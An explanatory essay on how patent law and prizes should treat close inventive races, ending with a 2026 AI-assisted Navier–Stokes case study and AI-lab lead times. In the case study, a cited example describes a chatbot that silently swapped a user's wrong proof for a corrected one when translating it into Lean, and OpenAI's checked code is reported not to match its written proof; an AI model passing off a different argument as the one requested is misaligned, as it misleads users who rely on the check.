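The philosopher Robert Nozick used Feinberg's distinction to defend private property on the basis of entitlement, but his theory would not automatically let A keep everything. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) adapted a limit on acquiring property from John Locke. People may take something that nobody owns only if this does not leave others worse off than they would be if they were still free to use it. Philosophers call this the Lockean proviso.

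Robert Nozick cites a case that resembles a close race. A traveller in a desert reaches the only water several miles ahead of others who are on their way to it, and takes it all. Nozick's proviso, that taking something must not leave others worse off, rules this out. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because others can still get the chemicals and have lost nothing they would otherwise have had.

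Like the researcher, an inventor with a patent normally doesn't deprive people of anything they would have had without the inventor. But the patent does deprive anyone who invents the same thing independently. Nozick concluded that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their inventions, though they might have to prove that they invented independently.

In practice, people who know about an invention seldom try to reinvent it, and it would be hard to tell whether those who did had worked independently. Nozick assumed that someone else would eventually have come up with the invention. He therefore suggested a time limit on patents, as a "rough rule of thumb" for how long independent discovery would have taken if nobody had known about it.

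A may then sell the invention on its own terms for three weeks. After that it has no right to stop B, and if the time limit fits this case exactly, it has no right to stop anyone else either. The invention yields 5.8 units of benefit over those three weeks, so the exclusive right can't be worth more than that to A. Nozick's rule gives the same figure as A's counterfactual contribution, although it concerns what A may prevent others from doing, not what A deserves.

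| If A had not invented it | How long A's patent should last | Value of the invention in that time |
|---|---|---|
| B would have finished in three weeks | Three weeks | 5.8 |
| B would have needed two years | Two years | 200 |
| Nobody would have found it in ten years | At least ten years | 1,000 |

A legislature usually can't find out which row applies, which is why Nozick offered only a rule of thumb. If others would have made half of all inventions one year later and the rest 39 years later, the average delay would be 20 years. A 20-year patent would then be 19 years too long for the first group and 19 too short for the second.

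It is also unclear whether Nozick's comparison should assume that other inventors could still hope for a patent. He asked only how long discovery would have taken without knowledge of the invention. If B took up the problem just to win a patent, independent discovery might take three weeks with patents and decades without them. And the proviso doesn't guarantee that A will recover the 300 it spent. Nozick was deciding what rights people may hold, so someone who also wants enough inventions will need the incentive argument.

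Other defenders of free markets have disagreed with Nozick and with each other. According to Reason's *The Patent Question*, the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand would have kept exclusive, time-limited patents for the first to invent. The economist Murray Rothbard would have given every independent inventor a right that never expired. In the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he argued that patents invade the property rights of people who make the same discovery later. Under his proposal, A and B would both own the invention, and nobody would need to estimate how much time separated them.

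Nozick's reasoning may also apply more widely than he intended. C4SIF's *Nozick on Intellectual Property* (2026) describes a paper arguing that it could justify time limits or inheritance laws for physical property. In one of Nozick's examples, somebody finds the whole supply of a medicinal substance in a remote place. Nobody else would have found it then, but it becomes more likely over time that somebody would have. Nozick thought this might justify limiting the finder's right to leave the substance to his heirs. A landowner whose ancestor claimed a field shortly before the next settler arrived might face the same question.

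### Knowledge that both laboratories inherited

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argue that neither A nor B could claim much of the 1,000. In *The Undeserving Rich*, published in Dollars & Sense, they write that modern wealth comes mainly from the knowledge of earlier generations, which people receive through no effort of their own. An American produces about fifteen times as much per hour as one did in 1870 without working any harder. They cite the economist Robert Solow's calculation that technical change accounted for nearly 90 percent of productivity growth from 1909 to 1949. Like Merton, they explain simultaneous inventions by this shared stock of knowledge.

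They would still give economic rewards to people working at the edge of knowledge, according to Democracy Uprising's *Spreading the Wealth* (2008), a review of their book. But they think society should receive much more of the resulting wealth.

Solow's figure supports this less than it seems to. He measured growth over forty years, so his 90 percent includes new ideas from those years. It suggests that knowledge mattered much more than extra labour and machinery, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge inventors had inherited and how much they added. Dividing the credit requires another method, such as the Shapley value, which gave earlier research two thirds of the 1,000.

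A can also reply that everyone had access to the same knowledge and only two laboratories turned it into this invention. If nobody else had been close, nobody else would have used that knowledge to make the invention within the ten years, and A could still claim to have made a difference of 1,000. Alperovitz and Daly's argument is therefore stronger in a close race, where B's progress shows that the inherited knowledge was enough for somebody else to succeed. But it doesn't strengthen B's claim, because B relied on the same knowledge.

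Even if A does not deserve the wealth that comes from inherited knowledge, society does not necessarily deserve it either. Sternberg (2010) makes this objection in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice* and argues that Alperovitz and Daly apply the idea of justice where it does not belong. Most people alive today did no more than A to create the calculus or the steam engine. If inherited knowledge is an unearned gift, nobody deserves the proceeds more than anyone else. Alperovitz and Daly could answer that people should share the gift equally, but that argument rests on equality rather than desert, and it would apply to A's income whether B was three weeks or thirty years behind.

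## Rewards that fit the size of the lead

If a winner who is three weeks ahead should not receive the whole 1,000, a legislature needs a rule that pays less for a short lead but still enough for somebody to start the work. Economists and lawyers have proposed several, which differ mainly in what the runner-up gets and whether anyone has to measure the lead.

### Paying for the time saved

Under the most direct rule, the winner would receive the invention's yearly value multiplied by the lead time. A would receive what Nozick's time limit would allow, such as 5.8 for a three-week lead, and B would get nothing.

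A reward based on the winner's lead can pay about the right amount in a risky race, though it sounds too small to support research. In Loury's random-arrival model, suppose five laboratories are competing and each would need a year on average if it worked alone. Each has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner will be three months ahead of the next laboratory on average. If a year's lead is worth 100, the average reward is 25 and each laboratory can expect 5, which is exactly what the fifth laboratory's entry was worth to the public. The two amounts match for any number of rivals from two upwards. If it costs 40 to take part, two laboratories enter, compared with 25 under winner-take-all. Each of the two expects 50, and a third stays out because it would expect only 17.

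This rule pays B nothing when A succeeds, but it still rewards B's value as insurance because it pays B in full when A fails. Suppose again that each laboratory has a 40 percent chance of ever succeeding, an attempt costs 100 and the invention is worth 1,000. With three laboratories, each has a 14.4 percent chance of being the only one to succeed, so its expected reward is 144, which is also the expected value the third attempt adds. This works only if the law can pay a lone success the full value. If the most it could collect were 500, the third laboratory's expected reward would be 72 and it would stay out, though its attempt is worth making.

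The rule does much worse when success is certain, because neither laboratory can recover its 300 if both start. Applying it also requires finding out when B would have finished, which is hard because B has little reason to finish once A has announced the result. The patent records that Thompson and Kuhn used to identify close races can help with near-ties, but a rival two years behind would usually leave no such record.

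The economist Carl Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Reform*, considered a version that needs no estimate of the lead. A's patent would last until somebody else independently made the invention, and then anyone could use it. After an exact tie, nobody would hold a patent. He did not propose the rule, partly because it gives too little to B, the second inventor, whose arrival benefits the public by ending A's monopoly. A would also have good reason to pay B to stop work.

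### Letting the runner-up use its own invention

A second inventor would need no payment if the law let them sell what they had invented independently. Copyright and trade-secret law already allow this. In *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property* (1998), Maurer and Scotchmer argued that patent law should too, so that a firm accused of infringement could defend itself by showing that it had made the invention on its own.

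Suppose a monopoly on the invention would earn 1,000 and, as in their model, sales fall steadily as the price rises. Two equal sellers would then earn 444 each, and three would earn 250 each. If research costs 300 per laboratory, a winner-take-all race attracts three laboratories, as before, but with the defence only two enter. Research spending falls from 900 to 600, and customers pay a markup one third lower than a monopolist's.

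The defence would lower prices even if A had no rival during the research. Suppose another firm could repeat the work for 300 after A's patent issued. It would earn 444 by selling against A, which is more than the work would cost. A can prevent this by licensing one competitor in return for a fee and a small royalty, which commits A to a lower price. A newcomer could then earn only 300, just enough to cover its costs, so it has no reason to start. In the model, A's profit falls by 7 percent, to 927, while the markup falls by 27 percent.

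This works only if rivals have to invent the thing again themselves. If a rival could copy it for 20, A would have to license about twelve firms to keep others out, and would earn about 280, less than its research cost. Maurer and Scotchmer also warned that the defence could delay inventions if larger rewards make firms work faster, an effect their model leaves out.

Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, proposed rules for this defence. The second inventor would have to think of the invention and get it working before receiving notice of the first inventor's work. The first inventor could give notice by writing to the second or by publishing where people in the field would see it, and the notice would have to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The second inventor would get no patent and could transfer the right to use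 the invention to only one other firm. Vermont wanted two sellers who would keep prices above cost, so that inventors would still have a profit to race for.

Vermont's main argument is that two inventors seldom reach the same result at the same time unless the reward is larger than necessary. If half of all inventions are over-rewarded, and two teams converge on 40 percent of those but only 5 percent of the rest, then 89 percent of the inventions that two teams reach are over-rewarded. Vermont admitted that this doesn't prove a smaller reward would cover anyone's costs. He thought it probably would, because the defence lowers the reward only moderately and gives the loser a consolation prize.

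A smaller reward can leave the winner better off. In one of Vermont's examples, A can develop an invention for $500,000 and earn $4 million from it. That prospect draws B into a race, which raises each one's costs to $1.5 million and leaves each with an expected profit of $500,000. If the invention would earn only $2 million, B may stay out, and A makes $1.5 million. The invention arrives a year later than it would in a race, but A and B together spend $2.5 million less on research.

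A could defeat the defence by giving notice as soon as it finishes. Vermont accepted this, and thought the law would still do some good because rivals would learn sooner that they had lost and stop spending. But A would then keep the whole patent after a three-week lead, the result the defence was meant to change. Vermont thought inventors could hardly prepare a proper notice in less than a few weeks, so B might qualify for the defence or might miss it by days.

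B could also pretend to have worked independently. Maurer and Scotchmer suggested "clean rooms", where a firm keeps its engineers away from the patent and tells them in writing only what the product must do. Knowing that something is possible can help, as it did with the atomic bomb, but they thought in most cases nobody doubts the invention is possible. Vermont doubted that anyone could study a patented invention and still invent it independently. His rule avoids the problem by accepting only work that B finished before notice, which B can prove with dated records.

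Merges (2014) described a consensus among commentators that patent law needs such a defence. But Lemley, in his comment on Vermont's article, *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?*, expressed three reservations and suggested four milder reforms. Vermont (2007) conceded in *The Angel is in the Big Picture* that two of the reservations were more or less valid and two of the reforms viable.

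### Prior-user rights

If someone was already using an invention when another person applied to patent it, a prior-user right lets the earlier user carry on, but the patent remains valid against everybody else. Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, modelled a case in which two firms invent the same thing simultaneously, and one gets the patent while the other gets the right to use the invention.

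Monopoly prices stop some people from buying a product they value at more than it costs to make, and economists call the lost benefit deadweight loss. If sales fall steadily as the price rises, a monopoly that earns 1,000 causes a deadweight loss of 500. Two equal sellers earn 889 between them and cause a loss of only 222. If a legislature lengthened the patent by an eighth, the pair would earn 1,000 again and the loss would be only 250. Shapiro proved that when patents are set at the best length, prior-user rights benefit society whenever two sellers cause less deadweight loss per unit of profit than one.

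The rights also influence what firms work on. Sharing an invention pays less than having it alone, so each firm has more reason to try an approach its rival isn't using. This would help if rivals choose projects that are too similar, as Dasgupta and Maskin feared. Shapiro found that some protection for prior users always helps in this model, but that full protection can push firms too far towards unpromising projects if two sellers would compete away nearly all the profit. The main drawback, in his view, is that inventors would have more reason to keep their inventions secret.

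The United States introduced a general prior-user right in 2011, when it moved towards giving patents to the first to file. Lemley (2024), in *Where Are All the Prior Users in Patent Cases?*, found that only four court decisions had ruled on the substance of that right by September 2024. Only one applied it, to refuse a preliminary injunction (a court order to stop selling before the trial). The old law let a defendant defeat a patent by showing that somebody else had invented the thing first, and that rule produced thirty appeal decisions in a comparable period. Japanese courts have decided 90 cases on their country's prior-user right, although patent lawsuits are much less common there.

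This may be partly because firms often sue late in a patent's life, and the right covers only patents issued since the change. But the right now applies to more than two thirds of patents in force. Lemley mainly blames the conditions that Congress attached. A firm must have used the invention commercially for more than a year before the patent holder applied. It can't move the work to a new factory, and it loses the protection if the firm is sold. Many other countries protect any use that began before the application. Germany and Japan also count preparations for use, and France requires only that the person possessed the invention.

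None of these laws would do much for B. If A applies for a patent on the day it finishes, B has nothing to protect yet. If A takes a month to apply, B will have finished a week before the application. B might then qualify in France, or in Germany or Japan if it had begun preparing to use the invention. In the United States it would need more than another year of use.

Lemley wants Congress to protect any use of an invention before the patent application and to let the user's business grow normally. Critics say that a firm with its own defence has less reason to get a bad patent struck down, though striking it down would also benefit competitors. Lemley thinks firms would usually still prefer to have the patent struck down, because that removes the threat.

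### Sharing the patent or the prize

Henry (2010), in *Runner-up patents*, proposes that later inventors share the patent if they succeed within a set time of the first. He found that this benefits society under very general conditions, and suggests that governments could set this window along with the length and breadth of patents.

The loss of incentive may be small. If two laboratories in the random-arrival model each need a year on average and the window is one year, the slower one qualifies 63 percent of the time, giving customers a second seller. With the profits used above, each laboratory's expected reward before the race is 465, which is 7 percent less than the 500 it would expect under winner-take-all. The expected reward would fall much further if the two sellers undercut each other until neither made a profit.

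The window also has to stay open long enough without inviting copying. If B may finish after reading A's patent, B can simply follow its instructions. If B must finish before A publishes, A can close the window early by publishing sooner. The patent office could keep A's application secret until the window ended, but rivals would then keep spending money to make something that already exists.

Where a sponsor pays a prize, it can give the loser a share. In the contest formula, rivals compete for the difference between winning and losing. If the winner receives W and the loser L, each of two equal rivals spends

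(W − L) / 4

With 1,000 to divide, the results are as follows.

| Winner receives | Loser receives | Each spends | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 800 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| 667 | 333 | 83 | 417 |
| 505 | 495 | 2.5 | 497.5 |

Low spending is good if the money saved would only have decided who wins, but not if it would have brought the invention sooner. The higher gains would also attract people who do no work and collect the loser's share, so a sponsor should pay second prizes only for finished results.

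Some prize sponsors pay only the winner, while others also pay the runners-up. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million for a better method of predicting film ratings. Two teams finished with the same score, and one received all the money because it submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier. The Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read scrolls carbonised by the volcano, paid its 2023 winners $700,000 and gave three runner-up teams $50,000 each.

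### Prizes, buyouts and advance purchases

A government can also pay the winner and let everyone use the invention, which avoids monopoly prices. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. According to the survey page *Prizes vs Patents*, the best choice depends on what the sponsor knows. Prizes suit valuable inventions that are easy to define in advance, while patents have an advantage when inventors know better than the government what people want. *Prices versus Prizes* (Spulber, 2014) defends patents partly because the prices buyers pay for inventions help guide further work.

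Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) concluded that, in their model, letting the inventor choose between a government reward and a patent is better than offering patents alone. Inventors who prefer a patent are no worse off, and customers gain whenever an inventor takes the reward. But A would never accept a reward worth less than its patent, so although the system can remove A's monopoly prices, it can't reduce what A receives for a three-week lead.

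The patent buyouts that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 have the same limitation. The government would ask firms to bid for a patent, pay the inventor more than the bids to reflect the invention's wider benefits, and usually let everyone use it. In a few randomly chosen cases it would sell the patent to the highest bidder, so that firms had a reason to bid what they thought it was worth. A could still cheat by arranging for a friendly firm to bid too much. Even with honest bids, if firms bid 1,000 for A's monopoly and the government paid double, A would receive 2,000 for being three weeks ahead. With an independent-invention defence, bidders would know that B could compete and would value the patent at only about 444. The government would therefore need to reform patent rights before buying patents out.

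Under an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a product that meets a set standard, and can buy from several suppliers. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. GSK and Pfizer both supplied them, and by 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. The vaccines were already far along in development in 2009, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises can increase supply than that they produce inventions.

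In 2020 the United States government agreed in advance to buy 100 million doses of Covid vaccine from Pfizer and 100 million from Moderna. Regulators authorised Pfizer's on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Moderna kept its order despite coming second because the government needed doses from both companies, whereas a second proof of the same theorem would be worth less to a buyer.

### Three weeks and two years

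Several of these rules treat a close runner-up and a distant one differently. The table assumes a monopoly earns 100 a year for ten years and two equal sellers earn 44 each.

| Rule | Three weeks behind: A | Three weeks behind: B | Two years behind: A | Two years behind: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patent | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Payment by lead time | 6 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Patent shared if B finishes within a year | 448 | 442 | 1,000 | 0 |
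| Prizes of 667 and 333, with a one-year limit | 667 | 333 | 667 | 0 |

Vermont's defence gives the same figures as the shared patent if A takes more than three weeks to publish.

When B is three weeks behind, the best rules let it use its own work. Both laboratories then recover their 300, customers get a second seller, and a court only has to decide whether B finished in time. A sponsor that can define the goal in advance could offer a second prize instead. Paying by lead time would match A's contribution more closely, but it would leave A 294 short. Paying by lead time makes more sense for research that will probably fail, and then only if the sponsor would pay the full value when only one laboratory succeeds.

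When B is two years behind, B has had time to read what A published, so a rule that protected B would often reward copying. An ordinary patent or a single prize is more suitable, although a reward of 1,000 is still five times what A's lead was worth. Payment by lead time would give A 200, less than the 300 it spent. That is fair if B was certain to finish anyway, because A's spending only brought forward benefits worth 200. But a court would have to guess what B would have done without A's publication, so a fixed patent term is probably the better choice.

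A legislature doesn't need to know in advance how far apart inventors will be, because with an independent-invention defence the first inventor keeps the full patent unless a rival finishes in time.

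## The 2026 race for the Navier–Stokes proof

An independent-invention defence works only if a court can find out when each rival finished and whether it worked alone. In September 2026, two teams using AI published results about closely related equations within a day of each other. The teams largely agree about the dates, but not about how independent the work was.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move by applying Newton's second law to a fluid treated as a continuous substance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a proof that an incompressible fluid moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or for a case in which its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blowup.

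### The forcing method

Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls forcing. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem allows a proof of blowup to include an outside force pushing the fluid, provided the force is smooth. According to Scientific American, most experts left this force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference.

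Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved, so that the total blew up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But the combined force was no longer smooth, so the method did not yet meet the Clay conditions.

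### From 15 August to 8 September

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They worked in a personal capacity, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Buckmaster's dates in The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August. On 22 August they verified it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They then began writing a version of the proof that people could read.

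According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It had been training a new model since 28 August. OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Clay problems. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. It also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force.

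OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth force. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge published late on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof about twelve hours later.

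### Two accounts of the same conversations

Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that news of the pair's progress had reached the company. By his account, OpenAI asked for details and offered him computing power. They spoke on 6 September, the day after the agents finished.

OpenAI says it contacted the pair because the rumour led it to believe that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the two results at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It says it learned only then that they had solved the forced Euler problem instead. It also offered to show them its prompts and, later, its proof.

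Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports Buckmaster's claim that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI effort, proposed that Buckmaster write the paper announcing the Navier–Stokes result. Under this proposal, the paper would acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem, and Alpöge would not be an author. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice brought up excluding Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

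Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. He denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work, and says Alpöge's job complicated any authorship of OpenAI's separate proof. He apologised for the career remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity. No independent inquiry has publicly resolved the disagreement.

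In both accounts, OpenAI offered to coordinate the releases and had difficulty with Alpöge being an author of OpenAI's proof. The accounts differ on whether this was an attempt to take credit from him. A fair bargain was unlikely because OpenAI already had a checked proof and knew it was ahead. OpenAI proposed the terms itself, whereas Darwin had at least asked two friends to judge between him and Wallace.

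### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Buckmaster has not accused the company of using them.

On 8 September OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training.

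The later statement is firmer, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the materials behind the investigation or the agents' full logs. According to The Pioneer, the investigation covered the previous two months of prompts. That period includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the year the pair spent developing their approach. The Week's *Proof* quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci, who asks whether OpenAI could even tell if its system had used their work.

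The law would probably not help the pair much even if it had. Im, a law student who examined the case, explains that researchers may lose trade-secret protection by typing their work into a company's tool. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas, and mathematical formulas generally can't be patented, so credit for being first is almost the only protection mathematicians have.

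### The declaration, the mismatch and the second proof

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage the subject. They accepted that AI may speed up real understanding, but objected that corporate races reward quick announcements more than readable arguments, proper attribution and careful review. The day before, OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company.

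In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written one. They illustrated the danger with a simple example, in which a user gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When the user told the chatbot to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the user's argument.

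OpenAI's proof has similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives (measures of how quickly a quantity changes) of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians are reading a different proof from the one the computer checked.

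On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Many experts had regarded the force in OpenAI's solution as a loophole in the wording of the problem. But the new proof depends on a file of numerical data that the pair did not release. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes about 600,000 lines of Lean code that assume the data exist. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim by 22 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

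The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have won general acceptance among mathematicians and to have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years, so no award is possible before late 2028. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### Whether the teams found the same thing

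By the strict definition, the September results were not a multiple, because the teams proved different theorems.

| | Without friction (Euler) | With friction (Navier–Stokes) |
|---|---|---|
| With a smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 15 August | OpenAI, 5 September |
| With no outside force | OpenAI, early September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, claimed on 20 November |

Zero force counts as a smooth force, so a blowup with no force is normally the stronger result. OpenAI's Euler theorem therefore goes further than the pair's, though it came more than two weeks later. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced version, and the pair have not claimed to have solved Navier–Stokes before OpenAI.

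The teams look much closer if we describe the discovery as a way to make the fluid equations break down with a smooth force. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means, and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Any similarity is weak evidence of copying, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their work and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

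### What a rumour is worth

OpenAI's effort started from a false rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Clay problem. The rumour could still be useful, because a laboratory choosing among hard problems doesn't know which ones its model can solve, and news that somebody else has solved one with similar tools is evidence that its model might be able to as well.

Suppose a laboratory thinks its model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem. An attempt costs 10, and a solution would be worth 200. On average the attempt would bring in 4, so the laboratory doesn't make it. It then hears a rumour that contains no mathematics, but that it considers 25 times as likely to circulate if such models can solve the problem as if they can't. The chance rises to about 34 percent and the average return to 68, so the attempt is now well worth making.

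A rumour would save more work if it revealed which problem had been solved, whether the answer was yes or no, or what method had succeeded. OpenAI says it knew only that two Clay problems had supposedly been solved, and says it tried every version of Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was working on a forced blowup. But two of the official problem's four routes to the prize allow a force, so a company that tried every version would have tried the forced ones.

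The decision to start was therefore not independent, though the proof itself may have been. Altman admitted that the decision was prompted by others' work when he wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI would pass Hill and Stein's test, since it had finished before the pair published. It would also pass Vermont's, because a rumour that somebody has solved a problem is not the detailed notice he required. Both tests check for knowledge of a rival's work, and neither would detect a laboratory that entered the race because it had heard the problem could be solved.

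OpenAI might soon have tried Navier–Stokes even without the rumour. It had a much stronger model, and on 26 October it announced results on three more long-standing problems, one of them related to another Clay problem. That suggests the rumour brought the attempt forward by weeks or months, although success in September may have encouraged the later work.

Understanding AI argues that rushing to finish a problem after hearing of someone else's promising early results breaks the norms of mathematics, because it would force everyone to work in secret. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who signed the declaration, similarly warned that treating open problems as targets could weaken mathematicians' incentive to share unfinished work, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI could reply that nobody owns an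 open problem and that the pair kept the credit for what they had proved. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it took something from them, but mathematicians would still have an incentive to hide their work. If a rumour is enough to set 10,000 agents to work, a mathematician has to conceal a project's existence as well as its contents.

### What each party added

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the strongest claim to making both September results possible. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. In the earlier example, the Shapley value gave two thirds of the credit to research that both laboratories needed. Their share here might be smaller, because OpenAI reached the Euler result by a different route, so its agents might have found another way to prove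 the Navier–Stokes result.

Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for the Euler equations, the step that had stopped the method's inventors. They also unintentionally caused OpenAI to start when it did.

OpenAI produced the whole of the final proof, but its counterfactual contribution depends on how long the pair, or somebody else, would have needed without it. Tao wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the pair's methods to Navier–Stokes, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought that repeating the existing techniques would not be enough, because friction smooths the flow. The pair already had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations, so OpenAI's lead may have been only months. The eleven weeks between its proof and the pair's November paper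 are a poor measure of that lead, because by then the pair could read OpenAI's work and were claiming a harder result.

Port points out in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the Clay rules let several people share a prize but don't mention AI. Grigori Perelman, the only person to solve a Clay problem before 2026, turned down the money, partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had relied on. If the institute looks for human winners this time, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may have a better claim than anyone at OpenAI.

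### What haste cost

Buckmaster wrote that one of the papers he and Alpöge released on 7 September "can only be described as AI slop". He apologised for it and blamed outside pressure. The two had wanted to spend weeks on the writing. The November paper was also unpolished, and Buckmaster explained on Mastodon, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting".

In September the haste mainly made their work harder to read, because Lean had already confirmed the Euler result. The haste did more harm in November, because without the missing data other mathematicians cannot tell whether the theorem is true.

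OpenAI has not said that haste caused the mismatch between its two proofs, but the mismatch makes the written proof harder to trust. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that even a certified answer does not really solve a mathematical problem until people have a proof they can understand and use. By that standard, OpenAI had an answer on 5 September but had not solved the problem.

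OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing. It told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. It can't have been racing for the $1 million prize, which it didn't intend to claim. It says it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and the announcement also advertised its model. The mathematics has no immediate practical use, so the public gained little from having it a few weeks or months sooner. In late October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof.

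## How far apart the frontier AI laboratories are

OpenAI may have been only months ahead on the Navier–Stokes problem, and its lead over other frontier laboratories in building AI models is rarely longer. Leads in building models are easier to measure because the companies release new models every few weeks and outsiders can run the same tests on all of them.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time there was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

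### Leads of models and leads of companies

A model can lose the top place to a newer model from the same company. Epoch AI's later list of record scores also has seventeen changes of top model after GPT-4, though not quite the same ones. In eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model, and in the other nine the lead passed to a different company. By that list, OpenAI had the best model for 86 percent of the time between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Google led for 39 days in total.

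A company's lead time is how long a rival takes to reach the same level. The table shows when another company first released a model that scored at least as high, based on the scores and release dates on the later list.

| Model | Released | Days in the lead | Days until another company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 | 84 |
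| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | 130 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 49 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 47 | 47 |

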